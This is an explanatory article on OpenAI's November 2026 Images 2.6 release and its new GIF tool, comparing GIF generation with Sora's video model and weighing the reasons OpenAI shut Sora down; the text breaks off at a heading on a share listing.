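# ChatGPT Images 2.6 GIFs and OpenAI's return to motion after Sora

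## What did OpenAI release in November 2026, and what had it closed?

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026. The most visible addition to the image generator is a tool for making GIFs. On March 24 of that year, OpenAI had announced that it would shut down Sora, a much larger product for making video with AI.

### The terms

When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture, it uses an image model, which produces still pictures from text or other pictures. Sora was OpenAI's video model, a type of model that produces continuous footage, sometimes with sound. The GIFs in Images 2.6 come from the image model, which draws several stills that ChatGPT then plays in order.

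A GIF (Graphics Interchange Format) is an image file that can hold several still pictures, or frames, which play in sequence without sound. CompuServe, an early online service, introduced the format in 1987. The file stores a display time for each frame and usually an instruction to repeat the sequence, which is why GIFs loop. Until now, most people, including the Android Authority writer Karandeep Singh Oberoi, have picked their GIFs from libraries such as Giphy and Tenor. In *ChatGPT finally adds the image tool the internet has been waiting for*, Oberoi (2026) expects the new tool to make GIFs more personal because users can start from a photo of their own face.

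An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another. OpenAI's API is a paid service that lets developers put its models inside their own software. A furniture shop could use it to show customers a sofa in a different colour without their opening ChatGPT. OpenAI also offers its image models inside Codex, its coding agent, which writes and changes software on instruction. The distinction between app and API matters for the dates below because OpenAI closed Sora's at different times.

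### What Images 2.6 added

A user can start a GIF from a sentence, a photo, an illustration or a rough sketch. *챗GPT 이미지 2.6, 프롬프트 한 줄로 GIF 생성…전 요금제 대상이지만 순차 배포* (송, 2026), a roundup of American and European coverage on the South Korean news site Wikitree, gives the example of a one-line request for a GIF of a dancing cat. Users can also describe the movement and specify which part of the picture should move. Someone with a photo of a café table could ask for steam to rise from the cup while everything else stays still.

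Once the GIF exists, the user can play it at any speed from half to double, step through it frame by frame, edit single frames, and ask for changes in a follow-up message. Oberoi notes that ChatGPT's older editing tools, such as those for resizing or removing an element, remain available. The user can share or download the finished file directly from ChatGPT. ChatGPT can animate still images and revise its own GIFs, but it cannot yet edit a GIF that the user uploads.

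Reports differ on whether ChatGPT could already make GIFs. According to 송, The Verge wrote that ChatGPT could not previously make one directly in one go. Oberoi writes that it could, but that the results were "not truly animated" because ChatGPT set two slightly different frames side by side to suggest movement. The two accounts are compatible if the older GIFs were a workaround. Either way, ChatGPT had no proper tool for making a smooth loop in October 2026.

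OpenAI pitches the feature partly at people who make pictures for work. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) mentions animating a brand mascot and "turning a product shot into an eye-catching loop". According to PCMag, as relayed by 송, the company also suggested reaction images, memes and animated storyboards, which let a creator try out a character's movements before producing a video. PCMag's reporter tried animating a man walking head first into a door and was pleased with the result.

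Besides GIFs, OpenAI added a way to save reference images. A user uploads a picture, names it, and types @ and the name to use it in later conversations, so someone who often draws the same pet, product or cartoon character doesn't have to upload it each time. OpenAI also says the new release is better at keeping characters, products and brand details the same through repeated edits.

OpenAI says the new release is also 50% faster. This could mean that the model produces 50% more images in the same time, so an image that used to take 30 seconds would now take 20, or that the waiting time has halved, to 15 seconds. The API offers developers two versions of the model, GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst. OpenAI says Flare can return an image in as little as six seconds at the low quality setting. It designed Sunburst, the more precise version, for medium and high quality settings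 and for work in which details must survive several rounds of editing.

Developers also received three new controls, according to 송. Image markup lets them mark the area of a picture they want the model to change. They can export a picture as SVG, a format that stores shapes as geometric instructions instead of a grid of coloured dots, so a logo stays sharp at any size. A complexity setting lets them choose how much planning the model does for an image.

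The product was already widely used. OpenAI counts 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, Codex and the API, or about 570 million a day. In September it reported more than 3 billion a week, so the total grew by roughly a third in two months. An older figure of 1.5 billion a week, which 송 also cites, covers only ChatGPT and so isn't comparable with these totals.

### Who received it

OpenAI offered Images 2.6 to ChatGPT and Codex users on every plan, on the web, on the desktop and in the mobile apps. The GIF tool was for everyone too, but it arrived in stages. On the day of the announcement, Oberoi described the new image model as rolling out and the GIF tool as "not out yet". 송 reported two days later that Decrypt, a technology news site, had looked for the tool in its own accounts and not found it. The German publisher Heise wrote that the release was gradual and that some users might have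 to wait a few days.

Other journalists had it early. PCMag's reporter made the door GIF, and TechRadar's writer animated a cat, according to the full headline of *ChatGPT's new Images 2.6 update can bring your photos to life*. November 4 is therefore the date OpenAI announced GIFs and began releasing them, though any given user could have received them somewhat later.

### What Sora was, and how it closed

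Sora was at first the name of a video model, which OpenAI previewed with sample clips in February 2024 and released to the public that December. On September 30, 2025, the company launched a successor, Sora 2, which also generated sound, and the Sora app, a social network for AI video. Users typed a description, received a short clip and could post it to a TikTok-like feed. They could also rework one another's clips, and a feature called "cameo" let them record their face and voice so the model could put them into invented scenes. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, a critic of the app recalls that it "launched with a splash" because of its "hyper-realistic content". Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) calls the app "popular-for-a-hot-second".

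The announcement of March 24, 2026 covered all of Sora: the iPhone app, the website and the API. OpenAI said it wanted to narrow its focus and its use of people and computing capacity, but it didn't give closing dates until later. *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, an OpenAI help page, states that the app and the web version ended on April 26, 2026 and schedules the end of the API for September 24. Developers had 151 days more than ordinary users, presumably because businesses need time to replace a video model they have built into their own software.

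The closure affected still images as well as video, because sora.chatgpt.com had handled both, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. OpenAI urged users to export their work and said it would permanently delete their data afterwards. It had not decided whether to offer one last chance to export after the closing dates. Customers could spend their remaining credits on Codex. The Sora research team stayed on to work on simulating the physical world for robotics, according to Axios.

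### The timeline and the length of the gap

OpenAI kept releasing image models while it wound Sora down. It launched Images 2.0 on April 21, 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0*, 2026), five days before the Sora app shut down. Images 2.5 followed on September 8 and focused mainly on editing and speed. The programmer Simon Willison wrote about it on his blog that day and listed a Flare and a Sunburst model for developers (Willison, 2026).

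| Date | Event | Time before the GIF release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI previews Sora | about 33 months |
| December 2024 | OpenAI releases Sora to the public | about 23 months |
| September 30, 2025 | OpenAI launches Sora 2 and the Sora app | 400 days |
| March 24, 2026 | OpenAI announces the end of Sora | 225 days |
| April 21, 2026 | OpenAI releases Images 2.0 | 197 days |
| April 26, 2026 | The Sora app and website close | 192 days |
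| September 8, 2026 | OpenAI releases Images 2.5 | 57 days |
| September 24, 2026 | Scheduled end of the Sora API | 41 days |
| November 4, 2026 | OpenAI releases Images 2.6 and begins to roll out GIFs | 0 days |

The gap is usually measured between the two announcements, which were 225 days apart, or about seven and a half months. That count suits questions about OpenAI's decisions, though the company must have made both some time before announcing them. People who liked making clips with Sora could use the app until April 26, so they waited 192 days, plus however long the GIF tool took to reach their accounts. For developers who used the Sora API until its scheduled end, the gap was 41 days.

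The Sora app lasted only 208 days, from the end of September 2025 to late April 2026, and OpenAI announced its closure on day 175. Seven months passed between the closure and the first GIFs, almost as long as the app had been available.

### Does a GIF count as video?

From a user's point of view, OpenAI has made a modest return to motion. A GIF and a short silent clip can be hard to tell apart, and with Images 2.6 both can start from a text prompt or a photo. Someone who used Sora to make a friend laugh can again ask OpenAI for a moving picture, and can do it inside ChatGPT without a separate app.

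The case against calling Images 2.6 a return to video is that its GIFs come from an image model and have no sound. OpenAI also suggests using them as animated storyboards, which creators make before a video, implying that the video itself will come from another tool. If a return to video means that OpenAI again sells a video model to the public, Images 2.6 does not qualify.

Choosing a definition would settle much of this disagreement, but OpenAI's intent is harder to determine. It may have added GIFs as a first step back towards the market it left in the spring, or because its image model had become good enough to draw the same cat a dozen times in a row. OpenAI has not fully explained its reasoning, so any answer has to rest on how the tool works, what it costs to run and what else the company has done about video since March.

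## How does ChatGPT make a GIF, and how does that differ from generating video?

ChatGPT makes a GIF from a handful of stills, while a video model such as Sora produces hundreds of frames as a single piece of footage. In both cases, a dancing cat has to look like the same cat throughout, which is harder for a model that makes stills.

OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers who use the API, is the fullest public description of the process. OpenAI has not published the ChatGPT app's settings, which may be different.

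### From a cat photo to a loop

If someone uploads a photo of a ginger cat and types "make it dance", the prompt doesn't specify details such as whether the cat stands on two legs or how many steps it takes. When developers use the image model within a conversation, a language model first rewrites the user's prompt to add detail. In OpenAI's example, the rewritten version of a prompt for a tabby cat hugging an otter adds that both animals are cute and friendly. ChatGPT probably fills in the details of the dance in a similar way, though OpenAI has not said so.

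The photo shows the image model what the cat looks like. The model plans the picture before drawing it, and for a GIF the plan has to include a series of poses. In a six-frame GIF, the cat might stand still, rise onto its back legs, lean left, straighten up, lean right and begin to sink down, with one pose per frame. Software then packs the six pictures into one file in order. The API can show developers up to three unfinished versions of a still while the model works, but with a GIF they receive only the finished animation. Complex image prompts can take up to two minutes.

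Because the GIF loops, a cat that ends on the far side of the picture will seem to jump back when the loop restarts. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* therefore advises users to give the subject a starting pose to return to and to say whether the camera should move. In its example, a monkey in a snowy forest lifts a paper lantern, looks up, blinks and lowers the lantern. The prompt also specifies that the lantern stays in the monkey's hands and the camera stays still. For the cat, a user could write: "It rises onto its back legs, sways left and right, then returns to its starting pose. Keep the camera still."

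The user may find the dance too frantic and choose half speed. This needs no new pictures, because doubling each picture's display time makes the dance last twice as long. The movement also becomes jerkier, since the cat holds each pose longer.

If the cat's collar vanishes in frame four, the user can open that frame and ask ChatGPT to put it back. This time the image model has to draw again, and it may alter other details. Few people would notice if the cat's whiskers moved slightly in a single edited photo, but in a GIF they would twitch once every loop. For edits in general, OpenAI recommends requesting one change at a time and listing everything that must stay the same. If part of a picture must remain identical to the pixel, it suggests pasting the corrected area into the original.

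Developers have fewer controls for GIFs than for stills. OpenAI's API reference, *Create image*, lists GIF output as a preview feature that requires access. Developers also can't combine it with a mask, which marks the area of a picture the model should change, so they have to describe in words what should move and what should stay still.

### The GIF format and its arithmetic

A GIF stores each frame's display time in hundredths of a second, so the API rounds requested times to the nearest 10 milliseconds. The format reserves two bytes for this number, which makes the maximum 65,535 hundredths, or almost 11 minutes. OpenAI's reference gives the same upper limit, but its developer guide sets a more practical range of 20 milliseconds to two seconds.

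Colour is a tighter constraint. A GIF frame can use at most 256 colours, while an ordinary digital photo can use about 16.8 million. A post in *The Official 4o and Dall-E image Megathread*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, describes two ways to choose a GIF's colours. Giving each frame its own palette produces the best quality for that frame, but colours may shift slightly during the loop. Using one palette for all the frames keeps the colours steady but makes them less accurate if the frames differ a lot. Ginger fur contains many similar shades, so it may look blotchy either way. OpenAI has not said which kind of palette ChatGPT uses.

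The format can also save space by storing only the part of a frame that has changed. This suits the café picture with steam rising from a cup, as long as the table is identical in every frame. If the image model redraws the table slightly differently each time, the saving disappears and the wood grain shimmers.

GIFs that developers make through the API have opaque backgrounds, which makes them less suitable for stickers. OpenAI offers transparent backgrounds there for PNG, WebP and SVG files but doesn't list GIFs, although the format allows transparency.

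A GIF's length is its number of frames multiplied by the time each frame is shown. Six frames shown for 0.15 seconds each make a 0.9-second loop. Ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second needs 240 frames, 40 times as many. The table compares these two examples with the limits in OpenAI's developer guide.

| Animation | Frames | Time per frame | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-frame dancing cat | 6 | 0.15 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
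| OpenAI's default GIF | 9 | 0.2 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Most frames at the shortest time | 16 | 0.02 seconds | 0.32 seconds |
| Most frames at the longest time | 16 | 2 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Ten-second video | 240 | about 0.04 seconds | 10 seconds |

The default is five pictures a second. Traditional hand-drawn animation often uses 12, so the dance will look choppy by comparison. A developer can shorten the display time, but at close to video speed the 16 frames last only about two thirds of a second. In the 32-second version, each frame would stay on screen for two seconds, so it would look like a slide show.

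### Does the model draw the frames together?

OpenAI has not said whether the image model draws a GIF's frames all at once or one after another. It has explained more about SVG files, saying that the image model first creates a reference picture, which a second model uses to write the SVG. *ChatGPT will now make you animated GIFs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't publicly detailed all the technical improvements in Images 2.6.

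Some of the settings suggest that the model draws all the frames in a grid on one large canvas, which software then cuts up. The default of nine frames would fill a three-by-three grid, and the maximum of 16 would fill a four-by-four grid. The frames also share a limit on total pixels, so a developer who exceeds it has to request fewer or smaller frames.

The monkey example also fits this idea. Each of its nine frames measures 512 by 512 pixels, or 262,144 in total. That would be too small for the model to draw as an ordinary still, for which OpenAI requires at least 655,360 pixels. In a three-by-three grid, the nine frames would form a 1,536 by 1,536 square with 2,359,296 pixels, well within the limits.

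This is only circumstantial evidence. OpenAI may cap the total to limit the computing one request can use, and it may allow smaller frames because people usually view GIFs at a small size. Developers can also ask for 7 or 11 frames, which don't fill a neat grid.

People had already used the grid method by hand. University at Buffalo's *Creating animations using generative AI and PowerPoint* shows staff and students how to ask for one picture with eight panels and turn it into a looping GIF. Bento's *Generating Keyframes with ChatGPT 4o* describes several hours spent refining prompts for sets of nine, 18 and 36 keyframes, the main poses in an animation. Drawing all the frames on one canvas lets the model match them to one another, but each extra frame leaves less room for the rest. If a GIF had the same limit as a still image, 8,294,400 pixels, nine square frames could measure 960 pixels a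 side, but 16 could measure only 720.

### Why it is hard to keep the frames consistent

An image model normally makes each picture from scratch. If a user asks for the same ginger cat three times, the second cat may have longer ears and the third an extra stripe. These differences matter little in separate pictures, but a GIF shows the pictures in the same place a fraction of a second apart, so the ears seem to grow and the stripe flickers.

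Copying the first frame would solve this, but the cat wouldn't move. The model has to change the legs while keeping the markings, and place the markings correctly when the cat turns. It also has to put the poses in a sensible order.

Video game developers have run into the same difficulties with sprite sheets, which are single images that hold all of a character's poses. In *Developing sprite sheets with gpt-image-2*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the model often produced incomplete sheets with repeated poses. The user says it also confused left and right, and could take "left leg" to mean the leg on the left of the screen. In an animation of a dancing cat, that error might make the cat step twice with the same leg.

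Code Mala Tang, who wrote a tutorial on sprite sheets, found that characters drifted around unless each pose lined up with a fixed point. Tang fixed this by keeping the middle of the body in the same column of pixels and the feet in the same row, then chose the seven most useful of ten frames and swapped the second and third to improve the rhythm. Both accounts concern the model behind Images 2.0, two releases before 2.6, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it still does.

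Longer animations also give the model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each frame independently had a 95% chance of being free of visible mistakes. The chance of a clean loop would be 0.95 to the power of the number of frames, which is 74% for six frames, 63% for nine, 44% for 16 and about one in 220,000 for 240. The 95% is an invented figure, and frames that the model draws together wouldn't be independent, but the calculation shows why requesting 240 separate pictures would be a poor way to make ten seconds of video.

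Researchers have found ways to keep a subject's appearance consistent from one frame to the next. *Text2Video-Zero* (Khachatryan et al., 2023) makes short videos with an existing image model, without extra training. Such a model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. The method refers to the first frame when generating each later one, which helps preserve the subject's appearance, and shifts the starting noise between frames to create movement. OpenAI has not said whether it uses a similar method.

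### How earlier image releases prepared for GIFs

OpenAI's two previous image releases had each improved something that a GIF needs. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a thinking mode, in which ChatGPT reasons about a request before drawing and can produce several images from one prompt. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, ChatGPT could make up to eight images with the same characters, as in a storyboard. Eight matching images are close to an animation, although the poses in a storyboard usually differ much more than those in successive animation frames.

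Images 2.5 focused on likeness and editing. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that the model is better at preserving the subjects of reference photos and more reliable over several rounds of edits. Image generators had struggled to keep people and pets looking like themselves, and Images 2.5 did much better than the previous model in Axios' early testing (*Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor*, 2026). Images 2.6 continues this work with saved reference images.

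OpenAI may not have planned these improvements as steps towards animation, since all of them would also help a shop that wants the same handbag in eight still advertisements. But one small product may have used the image model for animation before November. A user in *Developing sprite sheets with gpt-image-2* writes that the pets in Codex get their sprites from the model.

OpenAI warns in its guide to the image models that they may occasionally fail to keep a recurring character or brand element consistent across several generations.

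### What the first testers tried

The first published tests of the GIF tool, including PCMag's door animation, were informal. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here*, Graham Barlow describes uploading a photo of his cat and requesting a Halloween picture with a fairly simple prompt. He calls GIFs perhaps the more immediately interesting of the two main additions, but thinks saved reference images could be more useful in the long run.

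OpenAI's monkey is the best documented example, because the company published the prompt and all the settings. The monkey returns to its starting pose after 1.8 seconds, as requested. But OpenAI chose which example to publish, and the journalists' tests don't establish how often the tool fails. A better test would run the same prompt 20 times and count the loops in which the subject changes. It should include a cat that turns around or crosses its legs, since those movements are most likely to expose the problems that sprite makers reported.

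### How users made GIFs before Images 2.6

The older workarounds took more effort from the user. One was to have ChatGPT write code, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI上线Images 2.6* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Verge's coverage.

Code is enough for simple movement. A short program can enlarge a photo slightly more in each frame, so the picture seems to zoom in on the cat. It can also shake the photo or slide it sideways. It can't make the cat lift a paw convincingly, because that requires fur and floor that the original photo doesn't show.

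For a real dance, the user needed new pictures. *Creating Animated GIFs/WebPs Using ChatGPT*, a guide on OpenAI's developer forum, describes how to make them. The user asks ChatGPT for images one at a time, saves ten to a folder, numbers the files from 0 to 9, compresses the folder and uploads it to ChatGPT, which joins the images into a GIF. The guide also suggests repeating some frames in reverse order so that the loop has no jump. This works for a swaying cat but not for an opening rose, which would close again.

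Other users assembled the frames outside ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *You can make GIFs using ChatGPT* warns that users might need a site such as Giphy to turn the frames into a GIF they can share. gen-ai.news describes exporting stills and joining them with a separate tool as the usual method.

OpenAI's users could still make moving pictures after the Sora app closed, but it took patience. The image model can now draw the frames as a set, and users no longer have to handle the separate files.

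### How Sora generated video

Sora worked on a whole stretch of video at once. OpenAI's February 2024 technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators*, explains the method. One network compressed the video in space and time, so the main model had far less data to process. OpenAI then divided the compressed video into "spacetime patches". Each patch covers a small area of the picture over a short period, such as the tip of the cat's tail as it flicks upwards.

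To make a clip, Sora started with patches of random noise. Guided by the user's prompt, the model predicted what the patches would look like without the noise and gradually cleaned them up. Another network turned the result into pixels. Because Sora processed the patches together, the end of the dance could influence the beginning. OpenAI said that processing many frames at a time helped a subject stay the same even after it briefly went out of view.

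Sora treated a still picture as a video with one frame. It could also extend a clip forwards and backwards to make a seamless loop. So in 2024 Sora could make a looping animation of a cat, with many more frames than Images 2.6 allows.

OpenAI also trained Sora on video. Videos of real cats show how a paw lands and how fur swings after the body stops, while a still doesn't show where a raised paw came from or how fast it was moving. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained the Images 2.6 model on video or animation. If it used only stills, the model would have to infer movement from separate poses, which is easier for a two-second sway than for a ten-second dance.

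Sora was trained on footage, but its videos still had errors. In the 2024 report, OpenAI acknowledged that the model failed to show glass shattering correctly and that food didn't always change when someone took a bite. In longer clips, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. OpenAI said Sora 2 followed physical laws more closely, so a missed basketball shot would bounce off the backboard, whereas an earlier model might have moved the ball straight into the hoop.

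Sora 2 also had to match speech and sound effects to the picture throughout the clip. For example, when a cat's paws hit a wooden floor, the tap has to sound at the same moment. OpenAI published little about how Sora 2 did this.

Mistakes in a GIF are easier to repair because it has few frames. A user can find the one picture in nine that lacks the collar and correct it. Checking 240 frames of video by hand would take far longer, and each corrected frame would have to match its neighbours at 24 frames a second.

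## Why did OpenAI shut down Sora?

OpenAI said it closed Sora because it wanted to focus on fewer products and needed the computing power for other work. Press reports support that account and identify the other work as coding tools and business products, where OpenAI faced pressure from its rival Anthropic. Sora had also lost many of its users by then, which made it easier to give up.

### The app's rise and fall

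At first, the Sora app was available only on iPhones and by invitation, but it still reached the top of Apple's App Store chart. It passed a million downloads in less than five days, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. Axios notes that ChatGPT's app took longer to reach a million.

Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam* gives monthly estimates of the app's worldwide downloads on iPhone and Android combined. The estimates come from Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores.

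| Month | Downloads | Change from the month before |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.5 million | |
| October 2025 | 2.5 million | first full month |
| November 2025 | 3.2 million | up 28% |
| December 2025 | 2.2 million | down 32% |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million | down 45% |

The September figure of half a million downloads looks too high. The app came out on the last day of the month, and Neowin reports 100,000 downloads on the first day, so some of those counted for September probably belong to October. The later months matter more. Downloads fell 45% from December to January, as widely reported, and more than 60% from their November peak. By January the app had left the top 100 in Apple's US store.

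Sensor Tower, another analytics firm, estimates that monthly downloads peaked at about 5 million in October, then fell 47% in December, a further 36% in January and 31% in February, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Prepares For IPO*. The two firms disagree about the peak, probably because outside firms can only estimate downloads. Both found a steep decline over the winter, when new phones and free time usually help apps.

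Downloads count new installations, so they don't show how many people keep using an app. Sora kept only part of its audience. Kotaku cites a Wall Street Journal report that the app peaked at 1 million daily users and later had fewer than 500,000, or about one for every 20 downloads.

Users also spent very little. Appfigures put their total spending in the app at $1.4 million, or about 15 cents per download, with $1.1 million coming from the United States. Monthly spending peaked in December at $540,000. The total excludes what developers paid for the API and any share of ChatGPT subscriptions, but it shows how far the app was from supporting itself. AP (2026) describes Sora as an attempt to win attention, and potentially advertising money, from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. An advertising business would have needed a large audience that came back every day.

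### What OpenAI said

In its farewell post on March 24, OpenAI thanked users and acknowledged their disappointment but gave no reason for the closure. A spokesperson came closer to explaining it in a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), mentioning the company's focus, the growing demand for compute, and the Sora team's continuing research for robotics.

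In a podcast interview that TheWrap reported, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company had to concentrate its compute and product staff on a new generation of AI systems, which he described as automated researchers and companies. "It's always about compute," he said. He compared the decision with OpenAI's choice to concentrate on GPT-3, an early large language model, when it stopped several projects that were going well. He also said that three or six months earlier he hadn't expected to be in this position.

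The closure came at an odd time. According to TechInformed, OpenAI gave developers longer Sora clips and sharper output on March 12 and added a video editor to the app and website on March 19. On March 23 it published a blog post about Sora's safety standards. It announced the closure the next day.

*OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*, a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld, adds that executives had debated Sora's future for some time, but some members of the Sora team were surprised by the news on the morning of the announcement. Either the executives decided only in March, or they kept the decision from the people still building new features.

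Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a more technical explanation. In an interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*), he called Sora "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models that power ChatGPT. OpenAI builds the two very differently, so it would have had to pay for two lines of research. Brockman said the company didn't even have enough compute for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems.

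OpenAI kept image generation. Brockman said it was very popular in ChatGPT and used the GPT architecture, so OpenAI could keep investing in it without supporting a separate branch. This is the clearest explanation OpenAI has given for dropping its video product while continuing to improve its image product. But Altman and Brockman both had an interest in presenting the closure as a hard choice between good projects, so their account needs checking against the other evidence.

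### How much did Sora cost to run?

Press estimates of Sora's daily cost range from $1 million to $15 million. Forbes published the higher figure, a calculation, in the autumn of 2025, when the app was new. The lower figure comes from a source in the Wall Street Journal's report on the closure.

Windows Central quotes the Forbes calculation. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, assumed that making a ten-second clip took eight to ten minutes on four GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. That is up to 40 minutes of chip time, which would cost about $1.30 at a rental price of just under $2 an hour per chip. Forbes considered this plausible because OpenAI was charging developers $1 for a clip of the same length.

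To get a daily total, Forbes also had to assume how many clips people made, starting from an estimated 4.5 million app users. At $1.30 a clip, $15 million a day implies about 11.5 million clips, or 2.6 per user. The user estimate is close to Appfigures' count of total downloads by mid-November, so it may include many people who had tried the app and stopped. Futurism cautioned at the time that chip prices, efficiency and the numbers of users and videos were all "moving targets".

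The Journal's figure has a different basis. Kotaku quotes the newspaper as writing that Sora "was losing roughly a million dollars a day", which the Journal attributed to one person familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* describes the same sum as a cost. A loss is cost minus revenue, so the cost must have been somewhat higher. The app's revenue makes little difference, since it was only about $17,000 a day even in December, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the API earned.

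The table compares the two estimates by how many clips each user would have had to make. It uses Mathivanan's $1.30 a clip and treats the whole daily sum as the cost of making clips.

| Daily cost | Clips a day | Clips per user, with 1 million daily users | Clips per user, with 500,000 daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 11.5 million | 11.5 | 23 |
| $1 million | 770,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

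For the Forbes figure to be right at the app's peak, the average daily user would have needed to make 11 or 12 clips, and many people presumably opened Sora only to watch. One or two clips each is much more plausible. The Journal's figure therefore deserves more weight, at least for the months before the closure. It is still uncertain because it depends on one anonymous source, and the user numbers that make it look plausible come from the same newspaper. It's also unclear whether the million dollars included salaries or the training of new models.

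Mathivanan's price per clip could still be roughly correct, since the doubtful part of the Forbes estimate is the number of clips. The total is best read as a guess at what Sora might have cost if its early users had stayed and kept making videos. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026), however, repeated the $15 million as a current cost on March 25, next to a comment by Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, that the economics were "currently completely unsustainable". Futurism dates that comment to October 30, almost five months earlier.

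Even at the lower figure, Sora's losses would come to $365 million a year, but OpenAI could afford that. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (Field, 2026) puts the company's latest funding round at more than $120 billion. A year of Sora's losses would have used up about 0.3% of it.

Chips were harder to get than money. At $2 an hour per GPU, the whole million dollars a day would have paid for about 21,000 GPUs running around the clock. Axios reported that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power, and one of Reuters' sources said that Sora left other teams at OpenAI with less of it. In *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, Tangermann also takes the Journal's report to mean that OpenAI wanted the computing resources for coding and business products, and that the bills themselves were not the reason for the shutdown.

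OpenAI also cancelled all its training runs for new video models, according to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's reporting. This saved compute that the app's daily running cost may not have included. If OpenAI had only wanted a cheaper app, it could have limited how many clips people made and continued the research.

### The plan to put video in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in February 2025 that it would bring Sora's video generation into ChatGPT, but it abandoned that plan along with the app. Field reported in The Verge that the company would reverse its plans for video inside ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wouldn't support video generation there. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just killed Sora as company readies IPO and new 'Spud' model* describes the plan as shelved, a word that leaves more room for a return.

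This decision is better evidence of a compute shortage than the closure of the app, because a social network that loses its users is worth closing even if chips are plentiful. ChatGPT already had an enormous audience, so a video feature there wouldn't have needed to attract new users and might have drawn more requests than OpenAI had the compute to serve.

Even modest demand for video within ChatGPT could have used more compute than the whole Sora app. By an older count, ChatGPT users made 1.5 billion images a week. If they had asked for one ten-second clip for every 100 images, a rate invented here for illustration, they would have made 15 million clips a week. At an outside estimate of $1.30 per clip, that would have cost about $2.8 million a day, nearly three times Sora's reported loss.

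OpenAI could have restricted video to its most expensive subscriptions or set a low monthly limit. Instead it dropped the plan entirely, which suggests that it also wanted to free up the staff, or that it no longer expected to keep improving the model behind the feature.

### Falling use and stronger rivals

The loss of users can't explain the whole decision. As people made fewer clips, Sora would have needed fewer chips, so the app was probably becoming cheaper to run. An unpopular social feed also doesn't explain why OpenAI closed the API, whose customers were developers with their own products.

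The decline helps explain why OpenAI chose Sora when it needed something to cut. Closing an app that was adding 3 million users a month would have been much harder to justify. The Decoder, again drawing on the Journal, reports that people inside OpenAI also worried that Sora's low-quality, attention-seeking videos would damage the company's brand. Sora was also using scarce chips while bringing in little money, and it drew complaints about deepfakes and copyright.

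Sora's quality may have mattered too. Industry sources told The Verge that it had fallen behind competing video models. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked the more advanced version of Sora 2 below models from ByteDance, Runway and Kling. Catching up would have required more training and therefore more compute, which OpenAI had decided to use elsewhere.

This explanation calls for caution because Field's sources are anonymous industry figures who may work for Sora's competitors. Brockman called the Sora models "incredible" in his interview, though he was unlikely to criticize them publicly. The compute shortage could also have caused a quality gap, if OpenAI had already been giving its video researchers less compute than they needed. Weaker quality probably made Sora more expensive to save, but there is no direct evidence that it led OpenAI to close the product.

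### Coding, business customers and Anthropic

The best evidence of what OpenAI wanted to do instead comes from the week before the closure, when Fidji Simo, then its chief executive of applications, told employees that the company was "orienting aggressively" towards uses that make people more productive. OpenAI would pause its "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users, according to a CNBC report cited by Axios. Simo said this before OpenAI announced the end of Sora, so the company can't have invented it afterwards as an excuse.

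Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, focused on coding early. According to Reuters, its programming tool, Claude Code, had become popular with developers and given Anthropic an advantage with business customers. In The Decoder's account of the Journal's reporting, pressure from Anthropic finally led OpenAI to end Sora. Brockman partly confirmed this, admitting that OpenAI had done well in programming competitions but had paid too little attention to how its models handled the messy code that companies really use. He said that OpenAI had since caught up.

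OpenAI was competing with Google as well as Anthropic. Engadget traces the change of strategy to GPT-5.2, a language model that OpenAI released as its "code red" response to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Since then, OpenAI had courted programmers and data analysts because it saw business customers as a route to profit. A company may pay for a coding tool every month for each of its programmers, while Sora's users had spent an average of 15 cents per download.

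Brockman didn't accept that OpenAI was abandoning consumers for businesses. One of his two priorities, the personal assistant, is a consumer product. OpenAI was also planning a "superapp" that would combine ChatGPT, Codex and a web browser for use at home and at work. The company's other decisions partly support him. On the day it announced Sora's closure, OpenAI said it would stop trying to handle purchases in ChatGPT and help people browse products instead. But it kept testing advertisements in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT and developing image generation.

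A consumer product could therefore survive if it was part of ChatGPT and used the same technology as the company's other work. Sora had its own app and its own kind of model. It also needed the same chips as the coding agents, which OpenAI considered more urgent. Of the proposed causes, this one has the most support, because Simo's instructions, Altman's and Brockman's explanations, and the reporting by Reuters and the Journal are all evidence for it.

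### Preparation for a share listing

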